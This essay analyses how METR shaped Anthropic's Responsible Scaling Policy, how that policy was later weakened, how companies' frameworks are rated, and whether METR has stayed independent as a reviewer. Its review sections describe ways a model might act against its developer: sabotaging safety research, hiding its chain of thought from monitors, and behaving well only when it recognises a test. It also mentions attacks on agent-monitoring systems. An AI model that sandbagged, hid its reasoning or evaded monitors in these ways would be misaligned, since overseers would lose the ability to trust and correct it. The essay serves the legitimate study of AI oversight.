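Fisheries data could help test whether WWF, which helped found the MSC, is less willing to criticise it than other groups are. Christian and colleagues cite an analysis that classed 31% of MSC-certified stocks as overfished. The MSC disputed the definition, but on its own figures 27% of 45 certified stocks were depleted and 16% were still subject to overfishing. For each of these stocks, a researcher could record whether WWF commented, objected or stayed silent, and how long it took to respond, then do the same for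 Oceana and other groups that had no part in founding the MSC. If WWF spoke up less often about the same stocks, even after allowing for differences in budget and local presence, loyalty to a scheme it helped found would be a plausible explanation.

WWF and Oceana would still differ in ways that are hard to measure, and WWF may have been the milder of the two before the MSC existed. Comparing each group with its own earlier record would help. A better test would be whether groups became more critical after their ties to a scheme or company ended for an unrelated reason, such as a funder closing a grant programme. The researcher would also need the groups' unpublished letters and comments on drafts, to distinguish groups that argued hard in private from those that never argued.

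## What did outside help change in AI companies' safety frameworks?

Private letters and comments on drafts would be the best evidence of outside influence in AI too, but companies rarely publish them. The next best evidence comes from Anthropic, which named some of its helpers in 2023 and has listed many of its policy changes since, so readers can follow particular ideas from one version to the next. Outsiders supplied the basic design that a dozen companies now use. Anthropic has since softened or dropped several of the design's most demanding parts, and no outside group had the power to stop it.

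### Where the design came from

In September 2023 METR was still called ARC Evals and was part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed the kind of if-then commitments described earlier, under which developers would pause whenever their protections were inadequate for their models' abilities. METR also wanted each developer to prepare for such a pause and to give outsiders a way to check and criticise what it did.

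METR's first example was a model that could help people build biological weapons. If the developer couldn't prevent misuse, it would have to stop anyone from using the model, including its own staff. If it couldn't protect the weights from theft, it would have to avoid building more models with the same ability. The second example was a model capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that it could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. METR thought such a model would need very good security, because criminals or hostile states could use it to create unusually flexible computer worms.

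Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September, a week before METR's proposal appeared, so the two organisations had evidently exchanged ideas in private. Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In its announcement, Anthropic called the group's expertise "instrumental" in designing its testing procedures, but it also credited policy proposals from the UK, the EU and the US.

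ARC Evals' most specific contribution was to the tests for autonomous replication, which Anthropic developed in consultation with the group and Christiano. When it drew up its security measures, Anthropic also consulted the researchers working on a forthcoming report by RAND, an American research institute, on protecting model weights.

Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for advice and collaboration on its safety framework. That help may have included suggesting sentences, but Anthropic didn't mention this in its thanks and kept control of the text, so calling ARC Evals a co-author would overstate its role. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, may have come closer to co-authoring a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) disclose in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that SaferAI, where they worked, contributed to the process of writing the framework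 of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi.

In its documented work with OpenAI, by contrast, METR advised on applying a framework to one model, gpt-oss, which has downloadable weights. In October 2025, according to METR's *Updates*, it published its recommendations for the experiments OpenAI ran on gpt-oss under its Preparedness Framework, along with OpenAI's follow-up. The table places each role on the ladder of involvement described earlier.

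| Outside group | What it did | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| METR (then ARC Evals), for Anthropic | Originated the design and advised on the policy, especially the replication tests | Adviser |
| Authors of a RAND report, for Anthropic | Advised on protecting model weights | Adviser |
| SaferAI, for G42 | Contributed to the writing process | Adviser or co-author |
| METR, for OpenAI | Made recommendations on tests of one model | Adviser on applying the framework |
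| METR, for any company | Published example frameworks, which it calls "illustrative only" | None, unless a company uses the text |

METR now describes its role modestly, saying it "prototyped an approach" that many developers then built on. It has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it has assessed companies as well as advised them.

### What became of the outsiders' ideas

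Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. The later revisions are more frequent but seem smaller. Version 3.4, the latest that METR lists, has the same main headings as version 3.0, including the separate recommendations for the whole industry.

| Version | Took effect | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set out safety levels, tests and a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Made the replication threshold a checkpoint, added a threshold for AI research and dropped preset tests |
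| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and dropped the promise to define each new level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the main security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause and added risk reports, a roadmap and external review |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Kept the structure of version 3.0 |

The conditional pause was the core of version 1.0. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying a release whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded what its safeguards could handle. It would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods. It aimed to design tests that would give warning with a sixfold margin.

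In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the pause but dropped the preset tests. Instead, it had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that preset tests could miss new risks or give false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them all in advance. The change put the burden of proof on the company, which may be safer. But METR had wanted policies to name the specific observations that would show danger, and outsiders could no longer compare a model's score with a published pass mark.

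After 13 months, Anthropic weakened the replication threshold, the part of its policy to which ARC Evals had contributed most directly. Under version 1.0, a model that succeeded on half of a list of tasks would need Anthropic's stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Version 2.0 turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation but doesn't trigger the safeguards by itself. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought replication at that level called for ASL-3. None of the four thresholds in version 3.0 concerns replication. The idea remained in use elsewhere, for example in the policy of Magic, a smaller AI company.

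Anthropic may have been right to drop this threshold. Even in version 1.0, it thought a model at the ASL-3 level would be unlikely to survive on its own in the real world. But Anthropic's list of changes includes only its conclusion about replication and no test results, so readers can't easily tell whether it dropped the outsider's clause because it had learned something or because the clause had become inconvenient.

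METR also suggested an escape clause because it worried that cautious developers might slow down while reckless ones carried on, which could make the world less safe. The table compares METR's suggestion with what Anthropic adopted.

| Text | When the developer may go ahead | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case public as far as possible |
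| METR's suggestion, 2023 | When other developers pose unacceptable risks and it has exhausted other ways of preventing them | Tell its staff, board and government that its own work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, version 2 | When another developer passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
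| Anthropic, version 3.0 | In most circumstances, if it judges that the benefits justify the risks | Publish its reasoning and, if it relies on competitors' risks, describe its efforts to get regulation |

Version 2 is closer to METR's suggestion than version 1.0 was, because version 2 and the suggestion both allow a company to respond to ordinary competitors as well as rogue states. But Anthropic left out METR's condition that a developer first exhaust the alternatives. The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic took the idea from METR, because competition would have led Anthropic to the same idea. If METR did influence the clause, outside advice made the policy looser, since Anthropic had written in version 1.0 that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk from its own acceptable.

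Of the ideas that came from outside, external review has expanded the most. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic planned to have outside experts design tests and attack its models, but an employee reported to the board on whether the company was following the policy. Version 2.0 added outside experts' input on the company's assessments. Under version 3.0, outside reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of a risk report and publish a critique. They may publish anything that isn't confidential.

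Such a review is required only if the public report leaves out important information and a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. METR had already reviewed a pilot report in October 2025, four months before version 3.0. Practical work with an outside group may therefore have shaped this clause more than any advice on wording did.

RAND's lasting influence is its scale for measuring security. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels in its framework, and Anthropic refers to them in its own. But using the scale doesn't commit a company to a particular level. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect the most dangerous models at roughly RAND's fourth level, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves, but it doesn't promise to reach that level alone. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic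 had also narrowed its existing standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, arguing that they added little to the relevant risks.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it might lower if competitors did less. The company now starts from a lower standard, which it will raise if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

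Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. It also removed a requirement to show, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explaining why. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, so most of the commitments it dropped concerned future models.

In return, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. In each report, the company must cover its public models and any internal ones it thinks pose significant extra risks, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. Williams and Freund found no other leading company that did this in a structured way. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, such as ambitious research into better security. The goals aren't binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress.

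Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. One was that a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. Anthropic also found that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND described its highest security level as "currently not possible".

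The thresholds had also proved harder to apply than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but newer models are available by the time such studies finish. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

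Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped METR with the framing and language of its original proposal. He now argues that a company can't know enough in advance to choose rigid commitments wisely, and that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He thinks the old policy got Anthropic to make its models harder to misuse for weapons because that goal was achievable, but that the company could not have protected its model weights from the best state hackers without stopping for years. He also says that a voluntary pause by one company was never a main aim of the original idea.

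Karnofsky's move to Anthropic makes outside influence harder to assess. He helped with the original idea from outside, then rewrote Anthropic's version of it as an employee. METR's ideas may well have shaped version 3.0 through him, but by then he answered to the company.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The critic thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on Anthropic's commitments, and that abandoning them makes future cooperation harder, both with Anthropic and between companies and governments. Some people had accepted Anthropic's continued work on stronger models because they believed Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell behind.

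When a critic complained that Anthropic's policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since argued that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

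Anthropic's documents support both sides. Anthropic printed its commitment to pause in bold in version 1.0 of the policy, and in version 2.2 it still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But version 1.0 allowed the board to change the policy, and version 2 let the company lower its safeguards in response to competitors. Anyone who read the whole document could see that the commitment was revisable, but Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for letting people believe it was firmer.

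Some critics don't think Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable", and thezvi thinks it was better to admit the change early than to break the policy quietly later. Williams and Freund began with a fairly negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive, partly because Anthropic might otherwise have kept the pause on paper and then invoked the escape clause. They object that a company that blames a lack of collective action should push harder for regulation.

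Anthropic probably stayed within the terms of its policy but broke a promise in the ordinary sense, because its employees encouraged people to rely on the pause and the company benefited from that trust. METR's original design could not have prevented this, because METR asked only that companies not change their policies in a rushed or opaque way, and Anthropic published both the new text and its reasons. At the Forest Stewardship Council, environmental members could have blocked a comparable change by voting against it in their own chamber.

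### How raters score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. A company scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments.

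| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
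| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is high, but companies could do much better by borrowing from each other. A framework that copied the best clause on each criterion from other companies' frameworks would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. For example, Anthropic earned full marks for saying how often it would test its models, while OpenAI and G42 each got 90%, OpenAI for its internal advisory group and G42 for promising an annual external audit.

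Every company scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. None had a proper process for discovering new kinds of risk, and none stated what probability of catastrophe it would consider unacceptable.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company could do well with a clearly defined threshold that is far too high, or with commitments it ignores. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing the model and its test results, although it promised in its framework to share such results. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta ranks just above Google DeepMind here, but Google DeepMind is ahead in two other ratings, which also cover factors such as published safety research.

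The rating covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0 might lose marks for dropping the pause and gain some for letting external reviewers publish freely.

### Do companies with closer help score higher?

Anthropic and G42, the two companies with documented outside help in preparing their frameworks, came first and third of the twelve. They averaged 29%, compared with about 17% for the other ten. Two companies picked at random would both be in the top three about one time in 22.

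But SaferAI was rating a framework it had helped to write, which is a self-review threat. It disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can look for favouritism. Even if the scoring were perfectly fair, a company that took SaferAI's advice would naturally write a policy that scores well on SaferAI's criteria, which come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the raters. Without G42, the pattern rests on Anthropic, which scored one point higher than OpenAI.

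It is also uncertain which companies had outside help. METR was consulting "several parties" on these policies in 2023, and other companies may have received advice that nobody has described in public. Anthropic may have sought help because it already wanted a strict policy. Large developers also have more staff to write detailed frameworks than companies such as Magic or Cohere.

METR's idea also influenced all 12 companies. Their frameworks all came after Anthropic's, and many companies modelled theirs on it. Comparing the scores can therefore show at most whether closer help had an additional effect, not what effect the original idea had. Because companies copied one another, they also provide less evidence than 12 independent cases would.

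Studying more companies wouldn't solve these problems, but dated drafts would help, especially if they recorded what an adviser proposed and what the company accepted. A small example is METR's publication on gpt-oss, which sets the group's recommendations beside OpenAI's response. A similar record for a whole framework would show which advice changed the text and which the company ignored or would have followed anyway.

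### The spread to other companies and into law

METR may have had its largest influence on companies it never advised. In December 2025, it compared the 12 published policies and counted how many contained certain elements. The table matches those elements with the parts of METR's 2023 proposal.

| Part of METR's proposal | Closest element in the policies | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|---|
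| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protections | Security for model weights | 11 |
| Protections | Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Evaluation | Effort to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Evaluation | Timing of tests | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |

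All 12 companies mention oversight, but their median score for governance is only 20%. As with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, companies seem to have adopted the topics more readily than the demanding obligations. A third of the policies lack conditions for halting development, which were central to METR's idea.

Anthropic believes that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments also secured promises from 16 companies to publish frameworks, and four more companies joined later. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not yet published one.

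Companies can copy weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones. Williams and Freund worry that others will follow Anthropic in dropping its commitment to pause without adopting its risk reports. Some weakening came earlier and had other causes. xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released a model that exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

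The format has also become part of the law. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give regulators a framework with measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which is close to the commitment that Anthropic dropped.

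METR had hoped for something like this. It described voluntary policies as a testbed for later rules and warned that they would not be enough alone. It now has a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees the code, so its influence on European rules doesn't depend entirely on companies.

Lawmakers might have regulated AI risks without METR or Anthropic, since other dangerous industries already have safety rules, but the format of the laws is harder to explain without them. If outside help made a large difference anywhere, it was probably in shaping these laws, because they apply even to companies that would never have asked for advice. However, METR designed the format for companies to adopt on their own, and California still lets them choose their own thresholds. Companies can also keep their legal duties separate from their voluntary promises. Anthropic wrote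 a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations in December 2025, two months before it removed the pause from its RSP.

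## Have the groups that helped AI companies stayed critical?

METR's 2023 proposal gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its basic design, and METR now reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes under the policy. Its reviews became more critical between October 2025 and November 2026, while Anthropic was giving METR more access. But in its main reviews METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. It also admits that its need to stay on good terms with AI companies has affected some of its judgments.

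We have less evidence about SaferAI, the other group known to have helped with a framework. It gave G42, the company it had helped, a low rating of 24%, but a single rating can't show whether SaferAI had become milder. METR has judged the same company repeatedly, so readers can at least look for a change in its judgments.

### Four reviews of Anthropic's reports

In a risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reads a private version and publishes its opinion of the argument.

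| Published | What METR could see | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report on sabotage, internal documents and answers from staff | The risk is low |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report on sabotage by a newer model, and other private material | The risk is very low but not negligible, and parts of the argument are weak |
| May 2026 | Private evidence about whether AI could automate research | The risk is very low, but Anthropic's report doesn't show it |
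| November 2026 | Private report on automated research, and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help to bring about a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in its developer's safety research. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of this, partly because they couldn't reliably hide their reasoning on complex tasks. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought a model might learn to misbehave by something like instinct, without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could catch. It also thought the model might recognise Anthropic's tests as tests and behave well only during them.

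METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, some about the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. If training penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to hide that reasoning without changing its behaviour. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outside critic asking the same question would probably not have got an answer.

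METR's published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version, largely because Anthropic had fixed problems in the meantime. A few METR staff had also commented informally on early drafts of the risk report, so METR was reviewing a text that its own staff may have helped to improve. METR disclosed both facts in footnotes, which most readers will miss.

A non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic check the review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR also assessed the passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the risk report, mostly technical details about training, and found the cuts reasonable. METR did only a limited check of whether the company's answers were true. It had wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the official answers, but by publication it had done only one such interview.

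The March 2026 review covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it found weak reasoning in several places. Its main objection was that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed, which suggested there might be more. METR was confident in its conclusion partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that Anthropic did not have when it decided to release the model.

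METR had raised the same objection about tests five months earlier and had recommended measuring whether models can tell a test from real use. METR clearly kept raising the point even though it was unwelcome. It is less clear whether Anthropic had ignored the advice, because a more capable model may be better at spotting tests whatever its developer does.

METR also improved how it published its reviews. It released one review of the report's original version and another of a revised version, and told readers to rely on the first. Anyone can now compare the two to see which criticisms led Anthropic to change its text. In October 2025, readers had only the review of the final version.

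The May 2026 review was the harshest of the first three. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, that the models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

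METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. A less sympathetic reviewer might have said only that the report hadn't shown its conclusion to be true. But a government reading the review would want to know how dangerous the model was as well as how good the report was, and METR answered each question separately.

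METR's review had one gap. Anthropic's report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR noted in its updated review that it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence, although it had made that kind of judgment in October 2025.

### The reviews of autumn 2026

METR published three more assessments of Anthropic in under three weeks, on different terms. The first, on whether models might act against their developer's wishes in high-stakes settings, was a fairly light review based only on the company's internal report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the text. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

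The other two appeared on 5 November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks inside the company. One was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined what Anthropic had told the public in August about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

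METR could make this criticism only because it had read both the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

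Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not anything it had observed in current models. METR's review may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic had the same data and could have reached that conclusion alone.

The second document was METR's own estimate of the acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa reports that METR controlled the methods and conclusions and got more access than it had expected. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided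 its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Redactions limited METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) more than any of the earlier assessments. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss and warned that readers would have to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive.

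McCandlish's defence is plausible. A detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help its competitors do the same, the outcome METR worries about. But the same cuts also shield Anthropic's claims from outside testing, and Anthropic alone decides how to weigh that against the risk of helping competitors.

Four days later METR published a summary on much weaker terms. METR (2026) had tested a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before release, and Anthropic was allowed to edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR had written down its observations in September and referred readers to the November assessment for a fuller picture. It disclosed all of this at the top of the page, but a reader who knows only that "METR evaluated the model" can't tell whether the company influenced the wording.

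### Did the criticism become sharper?

METR first agreed with most of Anthropic's reasoning, then found a report inadequate, and later disputed how the company had described its own progress. Part of this shift can be explained without any change in METR, because Anthropic's models had become more capable and a reviewer applying the same standard would have had more to object to. The reports also covered different subjects. The fairest comparison is between the two reviews of sabotage, where METR's tone sharpened only modestly.

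The pattern still counts against the idea that fear of losing access keeps a group quiet. METR published its harshest review to date in May 2026, just before it needed something from Anthropic, when such fear should have made it mildest. Anthropic then let METR staff in for eleven weeks from August. In October Anthropic went further and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

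Anthropic may have seen an advantage in a tough reviewer. Odziemkowska and McDonnell found that companies faced less conflict after working with groups known for confrontation, and an AI company has the same reason to prefer a critic whom people believe. A review that finds fault with the evidence but accepts that the risk is low may help Anthropic more than unqualified praise. The harder test will come if METR concludes that a model is too dangerous and the company disagrees. That did not happen in any of the four reviews in the table. This may be because the risk was low, and Anthropic's critics would need to show that it wasn't before calling METR lenient.

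METR has published other kinds of unflattering findings. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of updates. In October it published similar findings about OpenAI, from an exercise it ran with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR's president, Chris Painter, has also testified to the US Senate about an incident involving OpenAI's agents, and no company could edit that testimony.

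Nearly all of METR's formal criticism of Anthropic concerns how the company applies its policy. The list of updates includes reviews of Anthropic's reports but no review of version 3.0, the rewrite that dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause. METR came closest to criticizing the policy itself in May, when it objected that Anthropic was watching for full automation and neglecting a large speed-up short of it. That objection concerns what the company should treat as dangerous.

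Self-review bias, which can make a group lenient about a policy it inspired, doesn't explain this case well. The pause was METR's idea and Anthropic had just removed it, so attachment to its own work should have led METR to attack version 3.0 in detail. A more ordinary explanation is that METR gets private evidence about reports, so it has more to add on them than on a policy anyone can read. METR also has an interest in version 3.0's expansion of outside review, because it is one of the few groups able to do that work.

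Individual staff are sometimes blunter than their organisation. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not on the November team, wrote after reading its work that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR officially said only that a crossing was "plausible". The difference may be smaller than it looks, because METR reviewed the models of July, while Cotra was writing about November.

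### What METR left out

The best evidence that access affects METR comes from METR. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But in the process notes to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, the group describes several concessions:

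- Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, until it had approved the use of its private information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction.
- It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
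- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions during it. It still stands by its conclusions.

The theory of access predicts this mechanism, and METR is unusually candid about it. Most organisations in its position would leave such a list out. Some of the concessions matter more than others. Any careful writer leaves out weak and marginal claims, and an evaluator that published every suspicion would soon lose its credibility. But METR had a reason to find claims weak when it decided which ones were, and readers can't check its judgment because the claims are missing.

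The right to leave quietly is more serious. The report names four participants, and outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth joined and withdrew. If a fifth company had left, and its monitoring was the worst of the five, the public would have read a true account of the other four and formed too favourable an impression of the industry. Because the pilot was voluntary, METR may have had to offer this right to get any company to take part.

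Avoiding comparisons also takes pressure off companies with poor safeguards, which have more reason to fix them if customers and lawmakers can see that their competitors do better. METR gave up this pressure, which SaferAI applies whenever it publishes a ranking.

### The case against METR's independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR continuing, employee-like access, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with an unqualified no. Several of Gyges's claims about METR's structure can be compared with what METR has disclosed.

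| Gyges's claim | What METR has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Staff are too close to the people they assess | Some staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and METR works in a research centre that hosts some of them |
| METR receives free tokens worth millions of dollars | It uses "significant free tokens" but gives no value for them |
| METR has too few people | It lists 27 technical staff |
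| Some of its money comes indirectly from investors in Anthropic | It names many donors, and says there are many others |
| Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes | It depends on good relationships with companies, and its criticism of redactions could affect future access |

Tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for, so free tokens are a payment in kind. Without them, METR would have to buy tokens or run fewer experiments. In its October update, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. METR meets the financial part of that standard more easily than the operational part. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably pay for a good deal of computing. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model that the developer wants to keep private.

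The claim about investors is the weakest. Gyges traces a $10 million grant that METR received through a programme at RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but concedes that this can't be proved. Even if they did, a donor with shares in Anthropic would influence METR only if METR expected its reviews to affect the next grant. METR has many other donors, so it has less reason to worry about any one of them.

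Gyges exaggerates METR's lack of staff but has a point. Gyges doubts that METR has enough evaluators for a game of poker, though METR placed six people at Anthropic in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For the acceleration study, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, to understand a company with thousands of employees. A team of that size can study one question well but can't watch everything the company does.

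The social ties are the hardest problem to dismiss, because METR concedes them and no funding rule would remove them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. The field is so small that a strict version of this rule might exclude most of the people who can do the work. A narrower version could still bar individuals from assessing a close friend's team.

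Gyges is right that METR has nothing like a bank supervisor's power. It can't fine Anthropic, demand a document or stop a release. Gyges also suggests that Amodei's comparison was meant to obstruct real oversight, but offers no evidence of intent beyond how poor the comparison is. The November assessment, published seven weeks later, counts against the claim that METR was never meaningfully independent. In it, METR told the public that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, which a group with no independence would not have done.

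METR was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion and to complain about the redactions, but it could not restore the redacted evidence to show its reasons. News reports tend to leave out such distinctions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, summarizes the findings and describes METR simply as "an independent monitoring group".

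### METR's rules

METR relies mainly on donations. It doesn't take money from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct. Many of those employees have become rich and give to AI safety groups, so without the second rule the companies' money could reach METR indirectly. METR also has income from public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, which have nothing to gain from a mild review.

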